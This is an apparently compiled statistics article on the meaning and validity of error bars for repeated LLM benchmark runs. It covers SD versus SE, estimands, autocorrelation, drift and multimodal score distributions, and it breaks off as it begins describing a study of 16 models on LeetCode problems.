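# Are standard deviation error bars valid for repeated LLM evaluation runs?

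## What does an error bar on an LLM benchmark score claim?

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs) is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A run is one complete pass through the benchmark, and it gives one score, usually the percentage of correct answers. A second run of the same model often gives a slightly different score, in part because language models normally pick each word partly at random. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) set the temperature (the control for how random the word choice is) to zero and fixed the random seed, but some models still gave different answers from run to run. The one model they ran on a local machine gave identical answers after they fixed the seed. They suspect that the others varied because cloud services spread the work over many processors, which finish in an unpredictable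 order.

Researchers often run a benchmark several times and publish the mean score with a "plus or minus" figure, frequently the standard deviation of the run scores. Readers tend to interpret this figure as how far the published score may be from the true score. That interpretation is valid only under certain conditions, and only once someone has defined the true score.

### Ten runs and several error bars

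Suppose someone runs a model ten times on a 200-question benchmark and gets scores of 72, 74, 73, 70, 71, 75, 72, 73, 69 and 71 percent. The mean is 72 percent.

The standard deviation (SD) describes how much single runs differ. The squared differences between the ten scores and their mean add up to 30. Dividing that sum by nine and taking the square root gives an SD of 1.83 points. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean comes from the same ten scores.

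The standard error (SE) describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole set of ten runs. It is the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.58 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 SEs, or 1.31 points, on either side of the mean, from 70.7 to 73.3. The factor of 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution for ten observations. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true mean.

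So "72 ± 1.8", "72 ± 0.6" and "72 ± 1.3" are all correct reports of the same ten runs, and published papers use all three kinds of bar. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to make clear whether a bar is an SD or an SE and which source of variability it captures; *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces the wording. Authors answering the same checklist question report different quantities. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports the mean and variance over 16 independent runs, *HelpBench* (2026) an SD of the responses to each question, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) 95% confidence intervals. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) uses half the range across three trials, which would be 3.0 for the ten scores above. Its three trials also differ in how many reasoning steps the problems need, so the half-range reflects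 differences in difficulty as well as chance. *Steamroller Problems* (2024) recommends the SD as "a good estimate of the uncertainty" when there are ten or more trials, but does not distinguish the uncertainty of one run from that of the mean.

Blackwell and colleagues prefer yet another bar, the prediction interval, because they care about whether somebody else's repeat would agree with theirs. It covers the likely result of future runs, and its half-width is

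$$t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}}$$

where $t$ is the same factor from Student's distribution, $s$ the SD, $n$ the number of runs in hand and $n'$ the number of future runs to average. For the mean of ten more runs the example gives 1.85 points, close to the SD by pure accident. For one more run it gives 4.3.

### Distance from the mean, distance from the previous run

The SD is a root mean square: square some distances, average them, take the root. The distances are those between each score and the mean. Another measure of precision applies the same recipe to the distance between each run and the next:

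$$\text{RMS successive difference}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2}$$

In the example, the squares of the nine differences between consecutive runs sum to 61, so the RMS successive difference is 2.60 points, or 1.43 times the SD.

That ratio is near what theory predicts for independent runs with a fixed mean. If a single run has an SD of $\sigma$, the difference between two such runs has a mean of zero and a variance of $2\sigma^2$, the sum of the two runs' variances. Its SD is therefore $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 1.41 times the SD of a single run. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but it does require the runs to be independent. If neighbouring runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the ratio falls as $\rho$ rises.

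If the same ten scores had come in rising order, from 69 to 75, the mean, SD, SE and confidence interval would be the same, because their formulas don't depend on order. The RMS successive difference, however, would drop to 0.82. A model that improved steadily during the test could have produced that sequence, and "a true score of 72, give or take 0.6" would describe it badly. Slow drift inflates the SD but barely changes the RMS successive difference, so comparing the two can help detect it.

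Kent, Hart and colleagues (1941) discussed this measure in *The mean square successive difference*. Von Neumann, one of the group, then studied its ratio to the variance in *Distribution of the Ratio of the Mean Square Successive Difference* (1941). MathWorld's *von Neumann Ratio* gives a value near 2 for a series with little correlation between neighbours, and the square root of 2 is the 1.41 above.

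Eye-tracking research routinely reports both the SD and the RMS successive difference. An eye tracker records where a person is looking many times a second, and the recorded position varies even while the eye rests on one point. Niehorster, Zemblys and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing gaze position signals and synthesizing noise during fixations in eye-tracking data*, ranked five trackers and found that the order depended on the measure used. The SMI RED250 came second by RMS successive difference (0.07 degrees) but fourth by SD (0.34 degrees), while the Tobii TX300 came fourth by RMS successive difference (0.30) and second by SD (0.23). The RED250's signal wandered smoothly over a wide area, whereas the TX300's jumped about a fixed centre, a difference that neither number alone would have shown. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026), a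 current guide for newcomers, still defines both measures, using the SD to indicate how stable the signal is in space and the RMS successive difference to indicate its speed.

### What each reading assumes

Runs are independent when a high score on one does not change the chance of a high score on another. A server fault that lowers three runs in a row breaks independence. Stationarity means that the mean, the spread and the pattern of correlation stay the same from the first run to the last. A provider who updates the model halfway through breaks stationarity. A distribution is unimodal when the scores gather around one peak. *Underlying Assumptions*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists similar assumptions for measurement in general. It includes random drawings and a distribution with fixed form, location and variation, but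 not a single peak.

As a description of the spread of ten scores, the SD requires no assumptions about how the scores were produced, so it is correct even if the model drifted between runs.

The SE also requires the runs to be independent and to share a common mean. When runs are independent, their variances add, so the sum of $n$ runs has variance $n\sigma^2$ and their mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Correlation between runs adds extra terms, and if it is positive, the mean is less certain than this formula implies. Without a common mean, there is no single value for the average to estimate. If some runs are noisier than others but all are independent and share one mean, the squared SE is still correct on average, so the SE does not strictly require full stationarity.

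The shape of the distribution matters when someone reads the SD as a range and says that about 68% of runs fall within one SD of the mean, because that figure comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve). Six of the ten example scores lie within one SD, where the rule predicts about seven. But if five runs scored 62 and five scored 82, the mean would still be 72 and the SD would be 10.5, so every run would fall within one SD of the mean despite being 10 points away from it. If those runs were independent, the SE would still be a fair guide to the precision of the mean, but the mean would not resemble any run's score. A lopsided distribution can also miss the 68% figure, even if it has a single peak.

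| Reading of "72 ± …" | Figure for the ten runs | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| SD: how much these runs differed | 1.8 | Nothing |
| SE: how much the mean of ten runs varies | 0.6 | Independent runs, fixed mean |
| 95% confidence interval for the true mean | 1.3 | As for the SE, plus roughly normal scores or many runs |
| About 68% of runs lie within one SD | 1.8 | Roughly normal shape; for future runs, an unchanged distribution too |
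| 95% prediction interval for the next run | 4.3 | Independent runs, unchanged distribution, roughly normal shape |

### Four different true scores

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a number is meant to estimate. A benchmark score has at least four possible estimands, and the same ten runs can provide ample evidence about one and almost none about another.

One possible target is the accuracy of this frozen model on exactly these questions. A repeat would use the same questions, so the only noise is the randomness in the model's answers, and the SE of 0.58 from the ten reruns is the right kind of error bar. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends this target for reporting on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems.

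Often, though, people want to know how the same model would do on new questions of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) calls this generalized accuracy, as opposed to benchmark accuracy. It applies the distinction to 22 models and notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of possible questions. Running the same 200 questions ten times provides information about new questions only through how results vary among the 200.

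A developer comparing training methods wants to estimate a third estimand, the average result of a training recipe over seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training). Ten runs of one finished model count as only one observation for this purpose because, even if they are independent draws from that model, they all share the effects of the same random choices in training.

The last candidate is a service over time, such as what customers get from a provider's model this month, through all changes of hardware and software. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of AI search, contrasts a controlled benchmark, where the questions and grading stay fixed and only the model's sampling varies, with a live search product, whose distribution of responses changes during the measurement. A model's name may not fully specify what someone is measuring either. Blackwell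 and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's, and got mean scores of 83.3% and 84.0%. Their test put the probability of so large a gap by chance at about 1 in 77, although the test assumes independent runs.

An error bar is valid only for a specific estimand, and a bar computed without choosing one can be wrong for every estimand of interest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) pooled 495 runs on coding problems, several per problem, and computed one interval as though all the runs were independent. The interval was about half as wide as it should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on the problems tested.

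### The present convention and its uptake

The usual reference for error bars on LLM benchmarks chooses the second estimand, new questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. The score $s_i$ on question $i$ then has two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. The first is the model's average score on that question, and the second is the luck of one particular answer, which averages zero. The central limit theorem states that the mean of many independent draws is approximately normal whatever the draws themselves look like, and it gives the standard error

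$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 SE either side of the mean $\bar{s}$. This is again an SD divided by the square root of $n$, but $n$ now counts questions, not runs. For scores of 0 or 1 it reduces, near enough, to $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. One run with 144 of 200 answers right gives an SE of 3.2 points and an interval of 6.2 points either side, nearly five times the 1.3 from the ten reruns. Neither is a mistake, since they belong to different estimands.

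Reruns help with this interval, but only up to a point. Miller averages the $K$ answers to each question first and then applies the formula to the question averages, which gives the mean score a variance of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to question $i$. More runs shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In the made-up example, if luck on one question has nothing to do with luck on another, ten runs bring the SE from 3.2 down to 2.7 points, and no number of further runs would bring it below 2.6. Miller warns against treating all the answers as one big sample, because repeated answers to a question are not independent draws from the super-population.

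Error bars also come out too narrow when related questions are treated as independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks many questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for that clustering, the SE rose from 0.44 to 1.34. He therefore thinks the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow. He also recommends comparing two models by their score differences on each question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and subtracting the scores cancels out that shared difficulty.

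The super-population is the framework's weak point, because benchmark builders write, collect and filter questions rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible ones. The population that the interval describes is therefore defined no more precisely than "questions of this kind." The formula also doesn't cover effects that shift a whole run at once. If a server fault lowers every score a little, the fault can't be detected from the scores within that run.

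Later methodological work has largely adopted and refined Miller's approach. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports data variance (from the choice of questions) and prediction variance (from the model's sampling) separately, so the result no longer depends on the number of runs. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows his advice on paired differences and clustering, and runs each configuration three times to check whether its comparisons hold up. NIST accepts the SD over $\sqrt{n}$ as valid for generalized accuracy but finds it too wide for benchmark accuracy. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gets a similar error bar by bootstrapping, which means redrawing its 615 questions at random, with repeats, 500 times and measuring how much the score varies.

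Only 16.0% of the LLM benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) did any statistical testing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that two leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, give intervals for the sampling of questions, but it finds no benchmark that separates out the variance due to prompt wording or temperature, which does not shrink as questions are added. *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026), a paper on compressing models, states that its results come from single runs without error bars. Guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, suggests using power analysis (calculating in advance how small a difference a test could detect) to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, but does not cover how to interpret the results (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language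 Models*, 2026).

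## How far off is the error bar when an assumption fails?

Metrology, the science of measurement, dealt with this problem long before LLM benchmarks existed. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), is the international reference for error bars. It recommends the SE for independent observations made under unchanging conditions, but warns that the usual formula may be inappropriate when the random variations are correlated, for example in time. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, calls randomness the most critical assumption behind a measurement and "the least tested".

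The harm depends on which assumption fails and how badly. For simple cases, a few lines of algebra give the size of the error.

### Runs that resemble their neighbours

Autocorrelation is correlation between a score and earlier or later scores in a sequence. A busy server that lowers the scores of several runs in a row would cause it. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the scores of runs $k$ places apart, and suppose the series is stationary, so that $\rho_k$ is the same throughout the sequence.

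The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Among $n$ runs there are $n-k$ pairs that lie $k$ places apart, and each has a covariance of $\rho_k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\left[n+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho_k\right]$$

If every $\rho_k$ is zero, this is the familiar $\sigma^2/n$. Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the formula back to 1935 and rewrites it as $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where

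$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

This is the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would fix the mean as precisely as the correlated runs in hand.

Suppose someone makes 20 runs of a model whose scores have a true SD of 2 points. Each run correlates 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step. The 19 neighbouring pairs add 9.5 to the sum in the first formula, the 18 pairs two steps apart add 4.5, and all the pairs together add 18. The bracket is 20 + 2 × 18 = 56, compared with 20 for independent runs. The variance of the mean is 56 × 4 / 400 = 0.56, so the true SE is 0.75 points. The effective sample size is 400/56, or about 7, so the 20 runs estimate the mean about as precisely as 7 independent runs would.

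Anyone who applied the usual formula to these runs would get an even smaller SE than this loss of information implies, because the sample SD also shrinks. The sum of squared distances from the sample mean can be split up as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean. On average the first term on the right is $n\sigma^2$ and the second is $n$ times the variance of the sample mean. Dividing by $n-1$ gives the expected value of the sample variance $s^2$:

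$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma^2\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

With independent runs, $n_{\text{eff}}=n$ and the two factors cancel, which is why the usual SD divides by $n-1$. When neighbouring runs rise and fall together, the sample mean moves with them, so the scores lie closer to it than to the true mean. In the example, the factors multiply to 0.905, and the sample SD is typically 1.90 points instead of 2.

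The usual SE is then 1.90/√20, or 0.43 points, while the true SE is 0.75, so the usual SE is too small by a factor of 1.76. A factor of 1.67 comes from treating the 20 runs as independent when they carry only as much information as 7 independent runs. The SD is also too small, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.05.

Halkos and Kevork (2002), in *Confidence intervals in stationary autocorrelated time series*, calculated how often a 95% interval built on the independence formula would contain the true mean. The last column below gives their results for 20 observations. They treat the SD as known, so their figures leave out the shrinkage of the SD, which the third column includes. In each row, as in the example, the correlation between observations $k$ places apart is the $k$th power of the correlation between neighbours.

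| Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size of 20 runs | True SE ÷ usual SE | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 56 | 0.59 | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 13.6 | 1.23 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.76 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.21 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.87 | 44% |

A weak correlation of 0.2 does modest harm. At 0.9, an interval that should fail once in 20 times fails more often than not.

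Errors of this size also occur in physical measurement. JCGM (2020), a companion guide on building measurement models, analyzes 100 temperature readings taken one minute apart from a heated bath. The temperature did not drift, but it varied slowly around its mean, so each reading resembled the two before it. The usual formula gives an uncertainty of 0.0003 °C for the mean, while a model that includes the correlations gives 0.001 °C, about three times as much. Zhang (2006) at NIST also rejected the usual formula for such data in *Calculation of the uncertainty of the mean of autocorrelated measurements*. Zhang proposed a replacement for stationary series and tried it on weighings and on line widths measured with an electron microscope.

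When neighbouring runs are correlated, adding more makes the mean more precise, but the error bar stays too short by roughly the same proportion. In calculations by Halkos and Kevork, coverage gets worse as the sample grows. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, it falls from 89% for two observations to 76% for 20 and 74% for 200. Much of that decline comes from treating the SD as known. In practice the SD has to be estimated from the same runs, and the usual SE is then too small by a factor of 1.79 with five runs and 1.73 with a very large number.

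How much precision extra runs add depends on when they take place. Suppose the 20 runs happened at half-hour intervals over ten hours, and that the correlation between runs fades with the time between them, not the number of runs between them. Fitting 40 runs into the same ten hours would raise the correlation between neighbours to 0.71 and the effective sample size only from 7.1 to 7.4. Spreading 40 runs over 20 hours would raise the effective sample size to 13.8. Zięba shows that as sampling of a fixed period gets denser, the effective sample size approaches a finite limit, which is about 7.5 here.

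How far off the error bar is depends on how long the correlation between runs lasts, as well as how strong it is between neighbours. If neighbouring runs correlate 0.5 and runs further apart don't correlate at all, 20 runs are worth about 10 independent runs, and the coverage in the tables of Halkos and Kevork is 84%. If the correlation halves at each step, the 20 runs are worth 7. If every run correlates 0.5 with every other, they are worth 1.9.

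That last case has a simple formula. When all pairs share one correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

and the first term stays the same however many runs there are. The scatter of the scores gives no hint of it either, since something that shifts every run equally leaves the distances between runs unchanged. The sample variance averages only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the usual SE is too small by a factor of 4.6.

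JCGM gives a physical example of such a shared effect. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction. The same problem arises when someone judges a training recipe from ten runs of one finished model, because all ten runs share the effect of a single training seed.

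Negative correlation makes the usual SE too large. If a high run tends to precede a low one, the errors partly cancel in the mean. When the correlation is −0.5 between neighbouring runs, then alternates in sign and halves in size at each further step, 20 runs estimate the mean as precisely as 56 independent ones. The sample SD is slightly too large, by 1.7%, but the usual SE is 1.71 times as big as it should be. An SE bar this wide is conservative, but it can hide a real difference between two models. Zięba notes that the vast majority of stationary autocorrelated processes in nature have positive correlations, so an overestimated SE is the less likely error. *Estimating population means in covariance stationary process* (Halkos and Kevork, 2006) also covers a mixed pattern, in which a correlation that starts out positive and then alternates in sign lowers coverage only to 87% at worst.

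### A mean that moves

All of these corrections assume the runs share one true mean. Suppose instead that a model's true accuracy climbs steadily from 70 to 74 percent over 20 runs, perhaps because its provider keeps adjusting it, and that each run has independent noise with an SD of 1 point.

Each score is then a level $\mu_i$ plus noise. The noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected sample variance, and the spread of the levels adds its own amount:

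$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma^2+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2$$

For a straight-line rise of $D$ points in total, the second term equals $D^2\,n(n+1)/\left[12(n-1)^2\right]$, which approaches $D^2/12$ as the number of runs grows. Here it is 1.55, so the expected variance is 2.55 and the SD is about 1.6, although the noise in a single run is still 1 point.

The climb barely affects the RMS successive difference. The level rises by only 4/19, or 0.21, points from one run to the next. Squaring that rise adds 0.04 to the 2.00 from the noise of two runs, so the mean squared difference is 2.04 and its square root is about 1.43. Dividing by √2 gives 1.01, very nearly the true noise.

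The usual SE is 1.6/√20, or 0.36 points. Whether that is too big or too small depends on what is being estimated. For the average level during those 20 runs, only the noise matters, so the true SE is 1/√20, or 0.22 points, and the bar is 1.6 times as wide as it should be. But few people want that average. For someone who wants the model's current accuracy, the mean of 72 is 2 points too low, which is more than five SEs. A 95% interval would run from about 71.3 to 72.7, and the model's true level was inside that range for only eight of the 20 runs.

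NIST warns that when the location drifts, a single estimate of it may be meaningless and the usual uncertainty may be "optimistically small". The example supports the warning about a single estimate. The usual uncertainty is too small for the level at a particular moment, but too large for the average over the period.

More runs do not solve the problem. With 80 runs over the same period, the usual SE would fall to 0.17 points, but the mean would still be 2 points below the final level. The interval would narrow around a value that describes only the middle of the period. If the extra runs came afterwards and the climb continued at the same rate, the mean of all 80 runs would be 8.3 points below the latest level, and the usual SE would grow to 0.56 points.

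Drift can also take the form of a random walk, in which the level changes by a random step before each run, including the first, with no tendency to return to where it began. If the steps have an SD of 1 point and there is no other noise, the expected sample variance of $n$ runs is $(n+1)/6$, so the usual SE is about 0.42 points for 20 runs and 0.41 for 80. But the true SE of the mean, as an estimate of the level before the first step, is 2.7 points for 20 runs and 5.2 for 80. The true SE is $\sqrt{2n+1}$ times the usual one, so the usual bar understates the error by a larger factor with each added run.

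No effective sample size can correct this. Zięba says the formulas hold only if the mean, the SD and the correlations exist and do not depend on the number of observations, and gives the random walk as a process that violates this condition. Zhang (2010) also calls the classical variance inappropriate for a random walk, and studies the Allan variance, a measure from atomic clock testing that is calculated from successive differences. The international standard *Evaluation of the uncertainty of measurements from a stationary autocorrelated process* excludes drifting series from its scope.

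JCGM reports the drift of a 200-ohm reference resistor that a national laboratory calibrated 20 times over about 15 years. Its resistance rose throughout. The 20 values have an SD of 0.023 parts per million around a fitted straight line, which is close to the known uncertainty of a single calibration. Their SD around the mean is about 0.25, ten times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the drift. The laboratory can use the resistor only because it knows from long experience that a straight line fits the drift of such objects, and even then JCGM cautions against extending the line beyond the data. Nobody has comparable experience of how a language model's accuracy changes from week to week.

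### Scores in two groups

An error bar can describe a model's scores badly even when the runs are independent and the mean is fixed. Suppose that 80% of a model's runs score near 60 and the other 20% score near 20, perhaps because the model sometimes uses an answer format that the grading program cannot read. This distribution is multimodal, meaning that it has more than one peak.

Let $p$ be the share of runs in the lower group, $d$ the gap between the two group means and $w$ the SD within each group. The overall mean lies $pd$ below the upper group and $(1-p)d$ above the lower one. Averaging the squares of those distances, each weighted by its group's share, gives $p(1-p)d^2$. The scatter inside the groups adds to it:

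$$\sigma^2=w^2+p(1-p)d^2$$

With $p=0.2$, $d=40$ and $w=1$, the mean is 52 and the variance is 1 + 0.16 × 1,600 = 257, so the SD is 16. The noise inside the groups contributes only 1 of the 257, so it barely affects the SD.

No run scores between the low twenties and the high fifties, but a reader who sees "52 ± 16" would expect runs to typically score in the low fifties and often land in the forties or sixties. About 80% of runs lie within one SD of the mean, more than the 68% of a normal distribution, but they all fall in a narrow band near the top of that range.

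Two peaks affect the SE much less, because for independent runs the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$ whether the distribution has one peak or two. A hundred runs would give an SE of 1.6 points, which accurately describes how precisely they estimate the long-run average of 52. A company that plans thousands of runs and cares only about the total number of correct answers could rely on that figure.

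The interval is only reliable with enough runs, though. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five independent runs all land in the upper group. Someone with that sample would see five scores near 60 with an SD of about 1 point, and would report a 95% interval of roughly 58.8 to 61.2. They could not tell from the data that the true mean is 52. If the sample does include a low run, the SD rises to about 18 or more, and the interval is so wide that it nearly always contains 52. Across all possible outcomes, the "95%" interval covers the true mean 67% of the time with five runs, 89% with ten and 92% with 20.

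These failures are hard to notice because the wrong error bars are also the narrowest. When scores are roughly normal, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the SD, and Student's t distribution widens the interval to allow for that. According to JCGM, an SD from ten normal observations is uncertain by 24%. In the two-level model, however, the SD from five runs is either about 1 or about 20, and no standard multiplier can allow for a group that the sample missed.

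NIST notes that the mean is a poor measure of the middle for some distributions and suggests choosing an estimator that suits the shape. JCGM gives an example where this works well, using 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour published by a chemists' committee. Of these, 23 lie between 2.2 and 5.3 micrograms per gram and one is 28.95. The mean is 4.3, higher than all but two of the readings, and the SD is 5.3, so "mean ± SD" extends below zero. A robust method, which gives less weight to extreme values, estimates the copper content at 3.21 with a standard uncertainty of 0.14.

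The same remedy would probably be misleading for the benchmark. The odd copper reading is most likely a mistake, and the flour has one true copper content, but the low benchmark runs are real behavior that the model shows one time in five. The median of a large sample would be close to 60 and would hide these failures completely.

### One cause, three symptoms

These failures can occur together. Suppose the model switches slowly between the same two levels, 60 and 20. After a run at 60, the next run has a 2% chance of dropping to 20, and after a run at 20, the next has an 8% chance of returning to 60. In the long run, 80% of runs are still at 60, so the mean is still 52 and the SD is still 16. But the model now stays at 60 for an average of 50 runs at a time, and at 20 for an average of 12.5.

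A single switch between two score levels can produce every symptom of all three failures. Suppose the first 12 of 20 runs score near 60 and the last eight score near 20. A histogram shows two peaks, and the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.84. A straight line through the scores falls by 55 points from the first run to the last and accounts for 72% of their variance, so a test for drift would also give a strong positive. The SD is 20, whereas the RMS successive difference divided by 1.41 is 6.6.

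Correcting for the three results one by one, as if they were separate faults, would be a mistake. For example, subtracting the fitted line would remove a trend that does not exist. If the line continued, the model would score below zero six runs later, but its score would most likely still be near 20 or be back at 60.

Whether this series counts as drifting depends on how many runs we observe. The chances of switching never change, so over thousands of runs it is stationary, with a fixed mean of 52 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring runs. Over 20 runs, its scores would be the same as those of a model that a provider had permanently damaged after the twelfth run. Only outside knowledge, such as a log of changes to the service, could distinguish the two cases.

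Most samples of 20 runs would contain no switch. The chance that all 20 fall in one upper spell is 0.8 × 0.98¹⁹, or 54%, and the chance that they all fall in a lower one is another 4%. If runs were independent, the chance of 20 upper scores in a row would be about 1%. So more than half the time, a careful evaluator would get 20 scores near 60, find one peak, no trend and no correlation, and report a mean of 60 with an SE of 0.2. That error bar would be accurate for the model's present level, but the mean would be 8 points above the model's long-run average.

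Estimating the long-run average with an SE of 2 points would take 64 independent runs, since 16/√64 = 2. With the slow switch, the runs are correlated, and Zięba's approximation for this pattern of correlation is $n_{\text{eff}}\approx n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. Each run then counts as about one nineteenth of an independent run, so the same precision would take about 1,200 runs.

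## What does the spread across reruns of one benchmark measure?

Reruns normally reuse the same questions, so the standard deviation of their scores reflects only how the model's answers differ between runs and doesn't show how the result would change with other questions.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice at temperature zero on 1,192 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. It scored 28.6% both times, and no question changed from right to wrong or back, so the SD across the two runs is zero. But if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, Miller's formula gives the score an SE of 1.3 points, and more identical runs would not reduce it.

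### The two parts of the variance

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly. Suppose, as Miller does, that the $N$ questions are random draws from a larger population. Across questions, $p_i$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the between-question variance. A single answer to question $i$ scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so its score has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The average of this variance over all questions is the within-question variance, $\sigma_w^2$.

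In this notation, Miller's formula for the variance of a score that averages $R$ independent answers to each question is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

If the questions are fixed, $\sigma_b^2$ drops out and the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NR)$, which the squared SE across reruns estimates. The SD across reruns estimates $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/N}$, so it reflects only within-question variance, as long as nothing shifts a whole run's scores up or down.

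When answers are simply right or wrong, the two parts always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so a mean and a rerun SD are enough to recover both. The ten runs at the start had a mean of 72%, an SD of 1.83 points and 200 questions. The within-question variance is 200 × 0.0183², or 0.067. The total is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.202, which leaves 0.135 between questions. The share of the total that comes from lasting differences between questions is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

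$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here it is 0.67. It is also the correlation between two answers to the same randomly drawn question.

The ICC can help readers work out what a published error bar means. Epoch AI, a research organization, reports a score of 0.55 ± 0.03 from 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. If the ICC were 0.7, the SE for new questions would be 3.0 points, the SD across runs 1.9 and the SE across runs 0.5. Epoch's charts show one SE either side of the mean, and 0.03 fits the SE for new questions. However, if the ICC were 0.3, the SD across runs would also be 3.0 points, so 0.03 alone isn't enough to tell which statistic the error bar shows.

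Lowering the temperature shrinks the spread across reruns without making the score a better guide to new questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false benchmark on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The within-question variance is then 1/6 and the between-question variance 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance falls to zero and reruns agree perfectly, but the between-question variance, which reruns cannot reduce, triples to 1/4. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Within-question noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and between-question noise at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same.

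Messing notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that reruns with one fixed prompt also miss the effect of the prompt's wording, and that only averaging over several prompts reduces this effect.

The SD of a few run scores is imprecise even as a measure of within-question variance. If the individual answers were kept, a more precise method is to calculate the variance of the answers to each question and average those variances. Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every question. Both were right on average, but the estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance, with a typical error of about 70% of the true value compared with 3% for the question-level estimate. The advantage is smaller when many questions always give the same result. If 80 of the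 100 did, the ratio of the variances would be about 100. The question-level method also assumes that results on different questions vary independently, so it misses anything that shifts a whole run.

### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both parts of the variance for 16 models. In March 2026 they collected the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model wrote five Python solutions to each problem under a detailed prompt and five more under a minimal one, usually at temperature 0.3. A solution counted as correct only if LeetCode's own judge accepted it. They dropped one problem because a provider returned no response to some requests, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged solutions. The medians below are for the detailed prompt and exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent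 or impossible to control.

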